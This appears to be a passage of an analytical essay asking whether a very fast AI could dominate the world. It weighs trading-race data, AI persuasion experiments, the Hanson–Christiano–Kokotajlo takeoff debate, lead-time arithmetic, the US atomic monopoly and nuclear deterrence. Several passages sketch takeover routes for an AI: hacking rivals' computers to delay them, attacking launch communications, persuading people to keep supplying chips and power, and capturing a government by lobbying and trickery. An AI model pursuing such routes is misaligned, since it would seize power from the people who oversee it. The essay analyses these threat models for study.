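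Aquilina and his colleagues estimate that these small sums add up to about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. Investors get slightly worse prices as a result, which costs them about 42p for every £10,000 traded. The researchers calculate that auctions like those Budish proposed would reduce the cost of trading by 17 per cent. The six most active firms won 82 per cent of the races, but they also accounted for 87 per cent of the defeats, because they were mostly racing each other.

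So a firm can make money by being faster without being more intelligent. But the firm that wins a race by 5 microseconds gets the whole £2, and would get no more if it were a million times faster than its rivals. Five billion dollars a year is a lot of money for a few firms, but nobody has used it to take control of the financial system. The firms also depend on rules that the exchanges could change. An AI trader with discoveries of its own could make much more, because it would know things that others did not, but its profits would come from the discoveries as well as from its fast reactions.

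### Faster arguments

An AI that can't prove what a discovery is worth might still persuade people to pay for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this, comparing AI models with several groups of people in almost 19,000 online conversations. In most of them, a member of the British public rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AIs moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

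The results also held when money was involved. In a separate experiment, professional fundraisers and an AI tried to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to a charity that the fundraisers' company had collected for for years. The fundraisers increased donations by 6.6p per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3p.

Speed may explain the AI's advantage. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply in 95 seconds, while the AIs wrote 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two days of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, and also tested AIs that had to write as slowly and as briefly as a debater. The coached debaters still lost to the unrestricted AIs by 4.1 points, but drew with the restricted AIs, with a difference of 0.0 points.

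However, the experiment limited both the speed and the length of the replies, so it can't show which mattered. There are good reasons to think it was length. The restricted AIs had just as many exchanges as the others, so the slower replies didn't cut the conversations short. But they made only about 12 factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the others, and across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted very well how far people changed their minds. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false, which would help an AI trying to sell an untested cure.

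Speed still mattered indirectly, since it let the AIs write at length in a live conversation. At the debaters' pace, a 294-word reply would take almost nine minutes, and six would take most of an hour. But the experiment's rules prevented the debaters from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited. A person allowed to paste in good prepared answers could close much of that gap. Even writing each reply in a microsecond would not have made the AIs more persuasive, because a reader needs more than a minute to read 294 words.

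None of this tests Vinge's prisoner, who has years to prepare every message. The AIs answered in under a second, and the ones whose answers were delayed didn't use the extra time to think. Longer thought might produce much better arguments. The results do bear on whether an AI could win over people who start out opposed. Of those who opposed a policy at first, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups. But these people only had an opinion about a policy, so the result may not apply to officials with orders to refuse or negotiators with something to lose.

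Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people after five to ten months, the AIs' influence on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The fundraising experiment had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. An AI that talked people into giving it chips and electricity would need them to keep supplying both long after the conversation, so it would have to keep persuading them or give them another reason to continue.

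## Whether rivals would keep a faster AI from dominating

People bargaining with an AI may be able to turn to other AIs. If one AI finds a cure for a disease, a rival that finds the same cure lowers the price the first can charge. A rival with the same weapons as the first AI can also resist it. Several writers think this competition would stop any one AI from dominating, however fast it was, because the rest of the world would be speeding up too.

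### One project against everyone else

Bostrom expected an intelligence explosion to encourage "a winner-take-all dynamic", in which only one project would probably go through it and gain a decisive strategic advantage. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2014 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He accepted that machines would eventually do almost every mental task better than people, and that this might make the world economy grow much faster. But he could not see how one project with a tiny share of the world's resources could go from being outmatched by a single person to ruling the world within weeks. He argued that it would have to improve its software faster than everyone else put together, though they were already trying as hard as they could.

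Hanson thinks "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which uses many specialised skills, or modules. A mind that does well at everything needs thousands of good modules, so nobody can improve all of it by changing one thing. He compares this to industry, which took thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Someone in the year 1000 who had heard that industry was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have wrongly expected a single blacksmith to forge it himself and use it to make his town submit to him.

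This argument applies better to a project that suddenly becomes cleverer than to one that suddenly becomes faster, because a single change, a faster processor, speeds up every module at once. Hanson also made an exception for brain emulations, because an emulation that almost works isn't much use and the first working one could bring a sudden gain. But AI companies often rely for their speed on chipmakers that also sell to their rivals. OpenAI's fastest models, for example, run on machines from Cerebras and Nvidia. A company that wanted to be the only fast one would have to design its own hardware or buy up the supply.

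Rough numbers help answer Hanson's question. The world has about nine million full-time researchers, each working around 2,000 hours a year. A mind running day and night at a million times human speed would do as much thinking as 4.4 million of them, about half the total, without losing any time to coordination. At 190 times human speed, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode, it would do as much as 830 researchers, about the staff of one large laboratory. So a single mind running at any speed now on sale would do far less thinking than the rest of the world. A mind a million times faster than a human might outthink the world, but only if nobody else had fast AIs.

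A reader of Hanson's post replied that one new idea can matter more than thousands of inventions. Doctors already knew how to wash their hands when the Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis realised that they were carrying a deadly infection to their patients. A fast thinker might well have more ideas like this, but other people can be slow to accept them. Semmelweis introduced handwashing at his Vienna clinic in 1847, and most of the profession still rejected his theory when he died in 1865.

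Christiano reached much the same conclusion as Hanson by comparing one project's output with the world's. Even if his billion-dollar project became 10,000 times more productive, it would produce only $10 trillion a year, about an eighth of world output at the time. To take the rest by force, the AI would have to be better at theft than everyone else. Christiano thought AI was better suited to production than to war, which also takes a lot of people and equipment. An AI might do well in a war against a completely unprepared world, but he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible.

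Christiano thought a small project was more likely to gain a large share of power through a sudden change in what is valuable. If the ability to do AI research became the world's most important resource overnight, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could suddenly have 90 per cent. He considered this unlikely, and even less likely if people discussed it openly. However, he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in ability would bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world.

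### How long a lead would have to be

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a project could dominate without making more discoveries than everyone else combined. In his model, every project can use all public discoveries and its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets therefore knows the most, even if the others together discover far more.

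He used military history to estimate how long a lead would be needed to conquer the world. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 per cent chance of beating the whole world of 1910. He concluded that a 30-year lead would have been enough in the industrial era.

Christiano expected AI to be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At that pace, 30 years of progress would take between about four months and three years, and Kokotajlo thought leads of that length were fairly common in technology. He reasoned that leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much, because people would still run the companies and governments involved. Investors might also support a company for years while it kept its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo put the chance that some project would get a big enough lead at 30 per cent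 or more.

A weakness of the comparison with 1939 is that Germany's factories had already built the tanks and aircraft that gave it an advantage over the armies of 1910. An AI project with 30 years' worth of secret discoveries would have only the designs, unless factories also worked 10 to 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo later found a different flaw, which he called his "big mistake". In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a rival gains 10 important ideas a year and the leader has 30 that it has kept secret, so the leader is three years ahead. Suppose also that dominating would take a 30-year lead, or 300 secrets. If everyone starts to make discoveries ten times faster, the rival would need only three years to match 300 secrets, so a three-year lead would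 be enough to dominate. But the leader no longer has a three-year lead, because the rival could match its 30 secrets in less than four months. The leader still has only a tenth of the secrets it needs.

He illustrates this with two identical cars that accelerate onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of their acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the gap in seconds shrinks. The wind stands for public discoveries, which he supposes provide 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis built on one such discovery, a result from OpenAI.

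Kokotajlo still thinks that a project needs a shorter lead as progress speeds up, and that one company could probably dominate if it did about 30 per cent of the strategically important research. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead and "win a war handily", but he did not expect a company to do so.

### What a week is worth

A short lead on the calendar can be a very long one in subjective time:

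| Lead on the calendar | At a factor of 100 | At 10,000 | At 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 100 days | 27 years | 2,700 years |
| One week | 2 years | 190 years | 19,000 years |
| Three months | 25 years | 2,500 years | 250,000 years |

These figures assume that the rival is not yet running, or thinks so slowly that its own progress hardly counts. If the leader's factor is s and the rival's is r, then

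extra thinking the leader gains in a week = 7 × (s − r) subjective days.

If both AIs think 100 times faster than a person, the leader's head start stops growing once the rival starts. A leader that starts a week earlier stays two subjective years ahead, but an equally able rival working on the same problems can learn within a week whatever the leader knows now. At a factor of a million, the head start is 19,000 subjective years, and the rival still needs only a week to cover it.

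A lasting difference in speed is worth more than a head start because the gap keeps growing. If the leader works twice as fast as its rival, then after a year the rival needs another year to reach the leader's current position. In August 2026, OpenAI's fastest model already wrote 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, yet in November Anthropic released a model that set a new record on Epoch AI's capabilities index. This is only weak evidence that a slower company can keep up, because the comparison uses the speeds customers get, and the companies may run their own research at other speeds.

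The leader also has to use its one-week lead before the rival catches up. A new chip takes about three months to manufacture, and a new chip factory takes years to build. After a week of thinking a million times faster than people, an AI might have designs for weapons that people would not have invented for thousands of years, but it would have only as many weapons as a workshop could make in seven days.

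Software is the main exception, because a program can spread around the world in minutes. Researchers at Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, could build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human help. The model worked from security fixes that had not yet reached users. An AI with a short lead might therefore do best to break into its rival's computers and delay the rival's start. If it ran a million times faster than a human, each day of delay would add another 2,700 subjective years. But it would have to get into every serious rival's systems, including any not connected to the internet.

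### How close the leading developers are

Epoch AI finds that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by an average of 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap in points can be roughly converted into a gap in time. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the lead at 169, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. That three-point gap equals about two and a half months of progress at the average rate.

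On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on Epoch's index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). That put Anthropic five points, or about four months, ahead of OpenAI. Eight days later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 on a different index, just ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index. OpenAI can't have developed Astra from scratch in eight days, so the two companies must have been working at nearly the same level for some time.

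The gap between the best closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, shows how long the leaders stay ahead of everyone else. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were an average of four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones. (The conversion is approximate, since 8 points would take almost seven months at 14 points a year.) Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at around three months in October 2025, and at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026. The UK's AI institute estimated the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

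Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used Artificial Analysis's scores to measure open-weight models' lag on 3 December. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true leads could be longer. The few known results suggest that the top two companies' private models are also close. In October, for example, both had models that could refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

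For an AI that thinks 190 times as fast as a human, a three-month lead amounts to 47 subjective years. AI companies already have leads that long over some of their competitors, and none has come close to dominating the others. But today's models can't do everything a good researcher does, so they can't turn all of that time into progress.

That may soon change. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded, became much more confident in November 2026 that it would. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is the point at which a company would rather keep its AIs and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AIs. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AIs will be better than top experts at virtually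 every task before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the Superhuman AI Researcher soonest, had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029.

If the forecast is right, a company's lead over its rivals could matter much more than it does now. An AI might take only months to go from replacing researchers to beating every expert, so a company three months ahead could finish that step before a rival had begun it. But its lead would be in ability as well as speed. Lifland and colleagues also think China could probably steal the training recipe for such an AI, and maybe the trained model itself.

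A rival that stole the AI would still need computers to run it on. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A rival with a seventh of the leader's computing power could run a single copy as fast as the leader could, but it would have far fewer copies. That would matter a lot in a contest between whole research programmes, though hardly at all in one between single copies.

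### Four years with the only bomb

The atomic bomb is the best-known example of a seemingly decisive technology that only one country had at first. German chemists split uranium in December 1938, and the United States tested the first bomb in July 1945. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues from this delay that rivals usually have time to respond between a breakthrough and the power it brings. Rivals also need only enough power to resist, which they can usually get sooner than the leader can get enough to dominate.

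Faster thinking would have removed only part of the delay. More than 80 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money went on the sites that produced uranium and plutonium, and about 4 per cent on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima was ready by early May 1945 except for its uranium, and the last uranium part was finished only in late July. Even infinitely fast designers at Los Alamos would have had to wait for the uranium. They might have saved more time earlier by finding a better way to enrich it, since the project built plants for three methods without knowing which would work best.

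The American nuclear monopoly lasted until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb. As Kokotajlo points out, the Soviets had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years. But the United States did not dominate the world in that time. It could not even stop the Soviet Union from bringing communist governments to power across Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin for almost a year.

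Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* draws a different lesson from the same years. John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb, wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947, before it had its own bombs. The essay says an attack would have won the contest automatically, and that the United States held back only because its leaders "weren't psychos". On that view, the monopoly gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage, which it chose not to use.

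The small size of the American arsenal makes this doubtful. The United States had 13 atomic bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but would not by itself make the country surrender. The monopoly might have become decisive if it had lasted another ten years, because by 1959 the United States had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

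An AI's position would differ in several ways from that of the United States when only it had the bomb, though. American leaders had moral and political reasons not to start another war, and an AI might have none. The United States led in one technology, but its scientists thought no faster than Soviet ones, so it could not keep producing new advantages. A bomb also requires uranium or plutonium, which take years to produce in quantity, whereas an AI that attacked through software could copy its weapon as often as it liked. But the United States in 1945 had about half of the world's industry and the strongest navy and air force. An AI starting from one company's data centres would have far fewer resources for turning its discoveries into power.

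### Defeating nuclear retaliation

Any AI that tried to conquer the world today would face countries that can destroy its data centres within an hour. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage only under two conditions. It would have to increase the country's military power very rapidly, because other countries could keep up with gradual improvement. It would also have to stop nuclear-armed rivals from credibly threatening to retaliate, because a country's advantage isn't decisive if a rival can still destroy its cities.

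Preventing nuclear retaliation would be hard even for an AI that thinks much faster than its rivals. Suppose a country keeps ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 35 per cent chance of destroying all ten. Even at 99 per cent for each submarine, there is about a one in ten chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy several cities. A new detection method might find all of them at once, but the attacker would still need to have the sensors built and placed in the ocean.

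Missile defence has the same problem. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which is about 57 subjective years for an AI that thinks a million times faster than a human. The AI would have plenty of time to work out how to intercept the missile, but it couldn't do so unless enough interceptors had already been built.

The AI might do better by breaking into the computers and communications that a country would use to order a launch. Its speed would help, since it could respond to every defence within milliseconds. But some countries have prepared for losing contact with their forces. Each British missile submarine, for example, carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister with instructions for what to do if the government has been destroyed, which an AI could not alter by hacking.

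Katzke and Futerman add that rivals who expected the AI to give its owner a decisive advantage would have a strong reason to strike before it was ready. These rivals could attack its data centres and chip factories with malware, conventional weapons or even a few small nuclear ones, and hope to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman think a country racing for superintelligence could avoid a serious risk of such a war only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project, or believed they could still win the race. They assume for the sake of argument that states behave rationally and that superintelligence would be decisive, to show that a race would be self-defeating even then.

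A project that relied on speed would be an especially easy target. The hardware for a very fast mind has to be close together, so a single missile might destroy it. A million slower copies could run in data centres on several continents, and an attacker would have to find and destroy them all.

Nuclear weapons offer much less protection against an AI that a government already relies on. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo points out that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagines a company, probably already controlled by its own AIs, taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and some trickery rather than war. No foreign country would have to surrender, and nobody would have an obvious moment to retaliate. But the AIs would have to win over officials, voters and courts, who take months or years to decide, and rival companies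 with their own AIs would be lobbying the same people.
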